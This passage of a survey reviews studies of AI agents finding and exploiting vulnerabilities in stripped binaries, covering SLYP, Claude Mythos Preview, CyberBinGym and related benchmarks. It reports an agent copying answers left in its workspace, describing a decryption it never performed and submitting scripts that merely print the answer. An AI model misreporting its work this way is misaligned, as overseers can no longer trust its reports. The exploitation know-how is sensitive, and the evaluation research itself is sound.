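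The tests covered vulnerabilities that appear only when two requests run at the same time. A known example, with a public identifier from 2024, is in a function called `SetPrintTicket` in a Windows printing service. The function does three things:

1. It reads the address of the old print ticket from a shared object and frees that memory.
2. It reserves new memory and stores the new address in the object.
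3. It copies the new ticket into the new memory.

If a second request arrives between steps 2 and 3 of the first, it frees memory that the first then writes to, which is a use-after-free. The compiled code still contains the reads, writes and frees, and it shows that there is no lock around them. But the function doesn't show whether Windows would ever run two requests at once. That depends on how the service is registered, so SLYP has a tool for looking it up.

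SLYP works in two stages. In the first, a language model uses IDA to read pseudocode, follow calls between functions and write a report on each suspected vulnerability. In C++ programs, many calls go through tables of function addresses, so ordinary pseudocode doesn't show which functions they reach. SLYP's tools work out the likely target and add it to the pseudocode. In the second stage, the model writes a proof of concept, a small program meant to crash the service. SLYP compiles it, runs it on a Windows virtual machine with a debugger attached, and returns the result to the model, which can try again.

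Lee and colleagues compared SLYP with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 20 COM objects. These objects had 379 functions that other programs can call, 64 of which were vulnerable. By default, the general agents could decompile, disassemble and look up functions, but not run anything. For the second stage, Lee and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities into 40 cases and told the agents which functions were involved.

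| Agent | Model | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False alarms | Working proofs of concept (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex with SLYP's tools | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| SLYP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code with SLYP's tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 4 | 26 |

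The zeros reflect missing tools more than weak reasoning. An agent that can't compile or run its proof of concept has no way to correct it. When Lee and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code only a tool that compiles and runs a program and reports any crash, each produced 13 working proofs of concept. With all of SLYP's tools, they nearly matched SLYP, so the tools seem to matter more than the rest of SLYP's design.

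Proving a vulnerability was harder than finding one, even with every tool. The best result was 27 proven cases out of 40, although the target functions were already identified. About two-thirds of the programs that GPT-5.4 submitted through SLYP ran without causing a crash. The choice of model also mattered more for proving vulnerabilities than for finding them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, found 42 of the 64 vulnerable functions but proved only 5 of the 40 cases.

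The perfect discovery scores are measured against a list of 64 vulnerabilities, which Lee and colleagues compiled from the findings of SLYP, Codex and Claude Code and from earlier reports by other researchers. They confirmed each entry by hand, but a vulnerability that everyone missed would not be on the list. The scores also combine the best of three runs for each object. SLYP uses the symbols that Microsoft publishes for Windows, so the agents saw names like `SetPrintTicket`, which a fully stripped binary would not contain.

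SLYP raised few false alarms compared with VulDec. With GPT-5.4, 64 of the 66 functions it flagged were really vulnerable. SLYP had an easier mix of functions, since 17% were vulnerable, and the kind of bug was specified in advance. But a rule-based analyser with the same advantages did much worse. Lee and colleagues' improved reimplementation of COMRace, an analyser for COM services, found 35 of the 64 functions at its most sensitive setting and raised 216 false alarms.

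The strongest evidence for SLYP is that it found 39 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before, although Microsoft marked one as a duplicate report. Of the 39, 31 were in Windows services and 8 were in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft has assigned public identifiers, called CVEs, to 23 of them and paid $203,000 in rewards. For the kernel, Lee and colleagues changed only the instructions to the model, and some of the bugs it found there were of types that the COM tests had not covered. Microsoft released the fixes after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned about these vulnerabilities from the fixes.

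In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience studying Apple's operating systems. They gave an agent access to IDA's decompiler, and it found a reproducible use-after-free in a closed-source driver. In another run, they forgot to start IDA, but the agent disassembled the driver with a standard command-line tool and still found problems. They don't describe those problems, and one accidental run is weak evidence, but it suggests that VulDec failed on raw assembly more because its model was small than because the input was assembly.

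### Claude Mythos Preview: rebuilt source and the original binary

SLYP reads a decompiler's pseudocode. Anthropic described a different approach in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong security skills. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first had the model rebuild plausible source code from a stripped binary. They then gave it both the source and the binary and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. In the prompt, they called the source a "best-effort" reconstruction and told the model to "validate against the original binary where appropriate". They repeated the search many times across the rebuilt project.

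The rebuilt source makes a large program easier to search, but it may not behave like the original. Some vulnerabilities disappeared from the rebuilt source in the Decompile-Diverge tests. The model can also introduce a false one, for example by making the `note` field too short, so that a safe copy looks like an overflow. Running the original binary could show that the copy is safe.

Checking reported bugs against the binary filters out false alarms, but it doesn't recover bugs that the rebuilding step removed. If the rebuilt `set_note` included a length check that the original lacks, the model would have no reason to report a bug there. It could find the bug only by also reading the binary, which is another reason to keep both the binary and the rebuilt code.

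Carlini and colleagues report that this method found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some let an attacker shut down servers remotely, some in phone firmware gave full control of the device, and others could be combined to gain higher privileges on desktop computers. None had been fixed at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of its documents on two of them, so that readers can later check that the documents existed in April.

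The announcement doesn't give a success rate for closed-source software, the number of programs searched, the number of false alarms or the cost. The results for open-source software are much more detailed. For example, about a thousand searches of the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The announcement therefore shows that the method can find serious vulnerabilities in closed-source programs, but not how often it does or how much the lack of source code hinders the model.

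In the open-source searches, Carlini and colleagues could also compile programs with AddressSanitizer, which they describe as separating real memory errors from invented ones perfectly. Closed-source searches normally lack this advantage because AddressSanitizer needs source code to add its checks, and adding them to the rebuilt source would test the reconstruction instead of the original. For Windows, SLYP uses a built-in debugging option that makes programs crash immediately on many memory errors. Logic errors are hard to confirm with or without source code, because the program may do nothing that an automatic tool recognises as wrong.

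### What deliberate obfuscation adds

Some developers obfuscate their programs as well as stripping them, transforming the code so that it does the same thing but is much harder to follow. The best recent evidence on how agents handle obfuscation comes from tests in which they had to recover a hidden secret rather than find a vulnerability.

The security company Quarkslab hid short pieces of text in small stripped programs for Arm processors and protected them in increasingly elaborate ways. It then asked Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and later with Opus 5, to recover the text. Agents were taking about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code when Quarkslab set an 80-minute limit for the task. They avoided the protected code or ran small parts of it separately, and never undid a protection. Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still makes an attack more expensive,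 but that an attacker can now run many agents in parallel and overnight.

Some of the agents' reports were false even when the answer was right. In one case, Quarkslab accidentally left the answers in the agent's workspace, and the agent copied them and described a decryption it had never performed. In other cases, it delivered a script that was supposed to extract the text but simply printed it. Agents also misread some of the protections as signs of malware and based the rest of their analysis on that mistake. Their reports sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

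Elastic, another security company, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a puzzle program protected with Tigress, an academic obfuscation tool. Heavy obfuscation greatly increased the time and computing cost of the analysis. Elastic also found that defences aimed at language models were quick and cheap to develop. The successful ones exploited limits on a model's input and budget, and its tendency to take shortcuts.

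A direct test would give a model the same vulnerability with and without obfuscation. Iozzo, a security researcher, tried this informally with one known bug, presented as source code, as a binary with symbols and as an obfuscated, stripped binary. But the model recognised the bug in the more readable versions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of obfuscation from that of the model's prior knowledge of the bug.

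Obfuscation may hinder a search for vulnerabilities more than it hindered Quarkslab's agents. They had a specific target and could often get it by running a small part of the program. An agent looking for an unknown bug has to understand many functions well enough to notice what is missing from one of them, and obfuscation would make each function take more work to read. However, a false report of a memory error is easier to catch than a false account of how an agent recovered some text, because someone can run the proof of concept on the original program and see whether it crashes.

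## Does missing source code still hold back AI exploit development?

SLYP and Claude Mythos Preview found serious vulnerabilities in programs without seeing the source code. Those results don't show how much the missing source held them back, because the same models might have found twice as many vulnerabilities with it. After finding a vulnerability, an attacker still has to trigger it with a real input and then turn it into an exploit, which gives the attacker something useful, such as a secret file or control of the computer. Missing source code could matter much more at one of these stages than at another.

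### Defining the handicap

The binary-only handicap is the difference that the source makes when everything else stays the same:

```
handicap = success rate with source and binary − success rate with binary alone
```

Both rates have to come from the same agent, working on the same targets with the same budget and the same hints. Each stage has its own handicap. Suppose an agent tries 100 vulnerable programs both ways:

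| Stage reached | With source | Binary alone | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the vulnerability | 90 | 70 | 20 points |
| Triggers it | 80 | 60 | 20 points |
| Exploits it | 20 | 15 | 5 points |

The agent exploits a quarter of the vulnerabilities it triggers, both with source code (20 of 80) and without it (15 of 60), so the whole handicap comes from the first stage, triggering the vulnerability. The last row alone understates how much the source matters. Missing source can also make the work take more time or money, which would cause failures under a tight budget but go unnoticed under a generous one.

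No published study appears to have measured all three stages this way on stripped programs for ordinary processors. Manuel and colleagues tested the same samples as source code and as pseudocode, but their models only had to label short pieces of code. Two 2026 studies of agents come closer to such a measurement.

### Android apps with and without source

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested five agents on 13 Android apps, first giving them only an obfuscated copy of each app and then, in a separate condition, the source code as well. Each run lasted up to two hours. The agent attacked either as a malicious app on the victim's phone or as a remote user with an ordinary account, and its exploit had to break one of the app's security rules. For example, no other app should be able to change the location that a home-automation app reports, because that location can unlock the front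 door.

The table shows how often at least one of two attempts succeeded. Each agent faced 25 combinations of app and attack.

| Model | App only | App and source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 24% |
| All five | 28.8% | 32.8% |

Overall, the agents' success rate was four percentage points higher with the source code, or 5 more successes in 125 runs. The source made a larger difference to the variety of vulnerabilities they exploited. Together the agents exploited 17 different vulnerabilities with the source and 12 without it, including seven exploited only with the source and two only without it. The success rates don't reflect this difference because the agents kept exploiting the same easy targets, with three vulnerabilities accounting for nearly half of all successful runs.

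Missing source code may be a larger handicap for commercial software. All 13 apps are open source, so a model could have seen their code in training. Android apps also mostly ship as bytecode for a virtual machine, which keeps more of the original structure than machine code, even when an obfuscator has changed the names. The successful exploits broke rules specific to each app, mostly about who may read or change something. None triggered the general checks for crashes and leaked secrets, so the result provides little evidence about memory errors.

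Having the source code made no difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, possibly because they refused to continue in 25% and 42% of their runs, respectively. For the other three models combined, the score rose from 28% to 35% with the source code.

### A near-comparison on known memory errors

In *Veritas*, Zheng, Jana and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding 20 known memory errors in 10 open-source projects. Three of their tests ran Claude Code on either the source or a stripped binary. Their own system, also called Veritas, uses only the binary. They counted false alarms on the seven program versions where they had checked every report from Veritas.

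| System | Input | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Source | 7 | 186 |
| Claude Code with code-review instructions | Source | 5 | 77 |
| Claude Code with binary-analysis instructions | Stripped binary | 5 | 10 |
| Veritas | Stripped binary | 18 | 0 |

Without source code, Claude Code therefore found between zero and two fewer errors out of 20, but its instructions differed as well as its input. The equal scores of five may also be a coincidence, since the two versions had only two errors in common. The binaries were unoptimised, which makes them easier to read than most commercial software.

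Veritas found far more memory errors without source code than Claude Code did with it. Veritas first uses program analysis to trace data from outside the program to risky memory operations. GPT-5.4 then examines each path, and other agents test the suspected errors in a debugger. Zheng and colleagues designed Veritas specifically for memory errors and chose the benchmark themselves, so the gap would probably be smaller on other bugs or benchmarks.

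One of the errors shows why having the source was not enough. A program reserves memory for a list and then fills it in a loop. Claude Code, reading the source, examined the right function but judged it safe because the memory size and the loop length came from the same number. It overlooked that the program multiplies this number by eight to get the size in bytes, although the multiplication was plainly visible in the source. If the number is large enough, the product wraps around and the program reserves too little memory.

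### CyberBinGym: from a security update to an exploit

Neither study follows an agent from a stripped program to a working exploit of a memory error. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks that start from a security update. When a vendor releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new binaries to find the flaw, then attack computers that still run the old version.

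The benchmark has 100 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 53 open-source projects, including image, document, networking and cryptography software. Each agent gets stripped binaries from before and after the fix, tools such as Ghidra and a debugger, and a running copy of the old program to attack. The agent gets no source code, vulnerability description or sample input. The programs are fairly large, with a median of 2,794 functions.

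Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt each program without sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer before stripping it. The binaries that researchers had originally used to find these vulnerabilities included sanitizers, whose checks would have revealed where the program fails. The team kept separate builds with sanitizers for grading.

Two independent checks measure success:

- **Recovery.** The agent submits an input that must cause the expected memory error in the old version and no failure in the new one. This combines finding and triggering.
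- **Exploitation.** The agent must retrieve a secret from the computer that runs the old program. Wijayadi and colleagues then read the record of each success and reject it if the agent got the secret through a weakness in the test setup.

Each agent had a nominal limit of 1,000 model calls, and the developers' safeguards were off. Cost and time are averages per task.

| Agent | Model | Recovered | Exploited | Cost | Time |
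|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 | 5.8 hours |

Including failed attempts, Codex cost about $140 per successful exploit and Claude Code about $250. Most failures came after the agent had triggered the vulnerability. Of the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, Claude Code stopped at a crash on 13 and Kimi Code on 17.

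These rates probably understate what current models can do, because the study did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, or the stronger models that have followed it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for Astra on hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests don't compare results with and without source code.

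### What the patched binary contributes

The fixed version is a strong hint, and an attacker looking for an unknown vulnerability would not have it. Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without it:

| Codex has | Recovered | Exploited | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | $31 |
| Only the vulnerable version | 11 of 20 (55%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | $37 |

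The patched binary narrows the search to the code that changed and lets the agent check that an input fails only on the old version. In 17 of the 26 successful exploits in the main test, the patch led directly to the vulnerability the agent used, according to the records.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Codex's results vary a lot between runs. When Codex attempted 20 tasks three times each, it recovered 68% of the vulnerabilities in an average run and 90% of them at least once across the three runs. A gap of seven tasks between two single runs could be partly luck.

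A written description of the vulnerability added little once the agent had both binaries. On 50 tasks, Codex recovered 45 vulnerabilities and produced 12 exploits without a description; with one, it recovered 43 and produced 10. Kimi Code did slightly better with a description, recovering 35 vulnerabilities instead of 32 and producing one exploit instead of none.

### Hardened programs

Wijayadi and colleagues also rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, adding standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. Codex still recovered 15 of the vulnerabilities, down from 18, but exploited only 2 of the programs.

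The protections probably account for only part of that drop. Codex had already exploited all 20 programs once, but its successes often don't repeat. The averages for the three repeated runs imply that it exploited five of those 20 programs at least once, but none of them all three times. A second attempt at the unprotected programs would therefore also have produced fewer than 20 exploits. Wijayadi and colleagues add that some hardened runs failed for technical reasons unrelated to the protections.

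The protections still blocked some attacks. In one task, Codex triggered the same error as before, but a protection stopped the program before Codex could gain control. An attacker with the source code faces such protections too, so they are not part of the disadvantage of having only the binary.

### Scores on tests that provide the source

Three well-known benchmarks test similar tasks with the source available. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent gets the source and a description of the vulnerability and has to write an input that triggers it. At launch, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%.

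*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an agent can produce a working exploit. The agent gets the source code, the files needed to build the program and a vulnerability to exploit. It has to obtain a secret, and a second model reads the record to confirm that the agent used the given vulnerability.

ExploitBench tests AI agents on 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gives them the patch for each one. Epoch AI explains that an agent can earn up to 16 flags per vulnerability, for steps ranging from reaching the vulnerable code to taking full control, and that the usual score is the average share of flags earned. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reports that Mythos Preview gained full control through 18 of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 through one.

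The table sets CyberBinGym's results beside the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement.

| Model | ExploitBench (source) | ExploitGym (source) | CyberBinGym exploits (binary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 30.3% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | 6% |

### Why subtracting the scores doesn't work

Comparisons between benchmarks give conflicting estimates of how much missing source code handicaps models, and none of them holds everything else constant. GPT-5.6's exploit rate on CyberBinGym is about 10 points below its ExploitGym score and about 58 points below its ExploitBench score. At the triggering stage, the best CyberGym scores are almost the same as CyberBinGym's 88%, which would suggest almost no handicap.

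The benchmarks give models different hints. CyberGym provides a description of the vulnerability, ExploitGym provides the vulnerability itself, and CyberBinGym provides the patched binary. Removing the patched binary lowered Codex's recovery rate by 35 points, which is more than most estimates of how much missing source code lowers performance.

ExploitBench targets a single, heavily protected program. CyberBinGym drew its tasks only from the CyberGym tasks its team could rebuild, and deliberately chose mostly complex ones.

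The benchmarks score exploits differently. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. ExploitGym rejects an exploit that uses a different vulnerability from the one supplied, while CyberBinGym accepts it. In four of its successful attempts on CyberBinGym, Codex judged the patched vulnerability to be of little use and looked for another.

On a newer set of V8 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a 300-turn limit and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI also removed ExploitGym's six-hour limit for its own models, but OpenAI says this had little effect.

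Models may remember some of the vulnerabilities in these benchmarks, because all of them are already public. A model that remembers the source code behind an old vulnerability isn't really working from the binary alone. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39.0% on the newer set, which contains 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. Wijayadi and colleagues saw no sign of memorised vulnerabilities in the CyberBinGym records they inspected.

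Vals AI's CyberBench test would be a better comparison for CyberBinGym. It uses vulnerabilities from the same public archives and gives the agent both the source and the binary, with no description of the vulnerability. The main difference is that CyberBench does not supply a patched version. It measures whether the agent can trigger a vulnerability, but not whether it can exploit one.

### The same model on Firefox and Windows

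Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, remove one of these differences by testing the same models on both kinds of target. The models saw the source changes for 18 security patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, but had only binaries and Ghidra's output for 21 Windows kernel patches.

| Model and stage | Firefox, with source changes | Windows, binaries only |
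|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, triggered | 14 of 18 (78%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Mythos Preview, exploited | 8 of 18 (44%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, triggered | 11 of 18 (61%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, exploited | 2 of 18 (11%) | 0 of 21 (0%) |

Both models triggered a larger share of the Windows vulnerabilities than of the Firefox ones, so a direct comparison would suggest that missing source code helps. Removing the source can't explain the higher Windows rate. The Windows runs came with Microsoft's public advisories and the names of the functions, while the Firefox runs had no advisory. The two programs also differ in how hard they are to crash and in what counts as an exploit.

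The missing source code may have slowed Mythos Preview down. It triggered its first Firefox vulnerability in about 12 minutes and its first Windows one in 31, not counting the time Ghidra took to prepare its output. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, which is a small obstacle for an attacker with a valuable target.

### Is the handicap mostly about understanding the program?

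Missing source code arguably matters less as an attack proceeds. Source code helps an attacker understand what a program does and where it goes wrong, but an exploit depends on where the running program keeps its data, which the source doesn't fully determine. In the shop's program, the source shows that `total` comes straight after the 16-byte `note`. It doesn't show what lies in memory after the whole order, because that depends on the compiler, the system and what the program did earlier. An attacker with the source would still have to examine the binary to find out.

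If the argument is right, agents should exploit about the same share of the vulnerabilities they trigger with or without the source. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 14 vulnerabilities it triggered on Firefox with the source (57%), and 8 of 18 on Windows without it (44%). Opus 4.8 exploited 2 of 11 on Firefox and 0 of 15 on Windows. Both models did somewhat worse without the source, but the numbers are small and the targets differ.

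Better support comes from studies of where agents get stuck. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, gave two agents 28 challenges from hacking competitions held after the models' training data ended:

| Stage reached | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the vulnerability | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| Learned where the running program keeps its code and data | 15 | 18 |
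| Completed the exploit | 11 | 16 |

The largest drop comes when the agent needs facts about the running program, which source code could not have supplied. Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that runtime protections matter more than hiding the vulnerability. Doubling the time limit from one hour to two raised the totals to 16 and 23, so some of the failures were due to the time limit. The challenges were also much smaller than commercial programs, and in a large program, finding the vulnerability may be the harder part.

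CyberBinGym provides some evidence that the difficulty of reading large binaries is not the main obstacle to exploitation. Codex recovered slightly fewer vulnerabilities in the most complex tasks than in the simplest (85% against 95%), but exploited more of them (27.5% against 15%). Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that larger programs may offer an attacker more opportunities, though the groups of tasks are too small to be sure.

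Other results from CyberBinGym suggest that understanding a program and exploiting it are not cleanly separate stages. In one task, Kimi Code spent its effort on a part of a PDF program that normal input never reaches, while Codex found a different error that it could exploit. In another, three agents caused the same kind of crash. Claude Code concluded that the error only let it read data, but Codex kept investigating what the program did afterwards and completed an exploit. Both failures came from misunderstanding the program after work on an exploit had begun, and source code might have prevented them. An agent developing an exploit also needs to know which fields a piece of memory contains, and structs are among the hardest things to recover from a stripped binary.

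Tests of pure reverse engineering weakly support the same conclusion. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) introduced SRE-Bench to test whether agents' success with source code carries over to binaries. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and Claude Opus 5 solved 12.5%. On CyberBinGym, the two models were 3 points apart at recovering vulnerabilities but 14 points apart at exploiting them. So an agent may be able to trigger an error with a fairly shallow understanding of a program but need a deeper one to exploit it. The wider gap in exploitation may have other causes, though, since GPT-5.6 also leads on ExploitGym, where both models have the source, and Codex spent almost twice as much per task as Claude Code.

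### Would better decompilation help?

Wijayadi and colleagues write that better decompilation or symbol recovery is not enough by itself to succeed on their benchmark. An agent also has to compare two versions of the program, build an input, learn from how the program reacts and turn the error into an exploit. Spence and colleagues write that an agent can identify a vulnerability without recovering the original names, types or source code.

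Earlier results fit both views. In tests by Doria and colleagues on two small programs, strong models did about as well with pseudocode as with the original source. Recovered code can even make exploit development harder, because some vulnerabilities disappear when a model rewrites a function. This was less of a problem for agents on CyberBinGym, because they could always run the original binary.

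None of this shows that better decompilation would be useless on large programs. Wijayadi and colleagues did not vary the quality of the decompiled code, so their caution about what decompilation scores mean is not an experimental result. However, GPT-6 Astra's high score on SRE-Bench suggests that the newest models can understand many binaries with the tools they already have, which would leave less for a specialised decompiler to add.

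Researchers could directly test whether missing source code still holds back AI exploit development by using the 604 pairs of vulnerable and fixed binaries that passed Wijayadi and colleagues' checks, all from open-source projects. They could give one agent the same tasks in three forms: the binary alone, the binary with code recovered by a model, and the binary with the original source. The difference in performance between the first and third forms would measure the handicap at each stage, and results on the second would show how much of it decompilation removes. The tasks would have to include vulnerabilities newer than the agent's training data, because the agent might otherwise rely on remembered source code.
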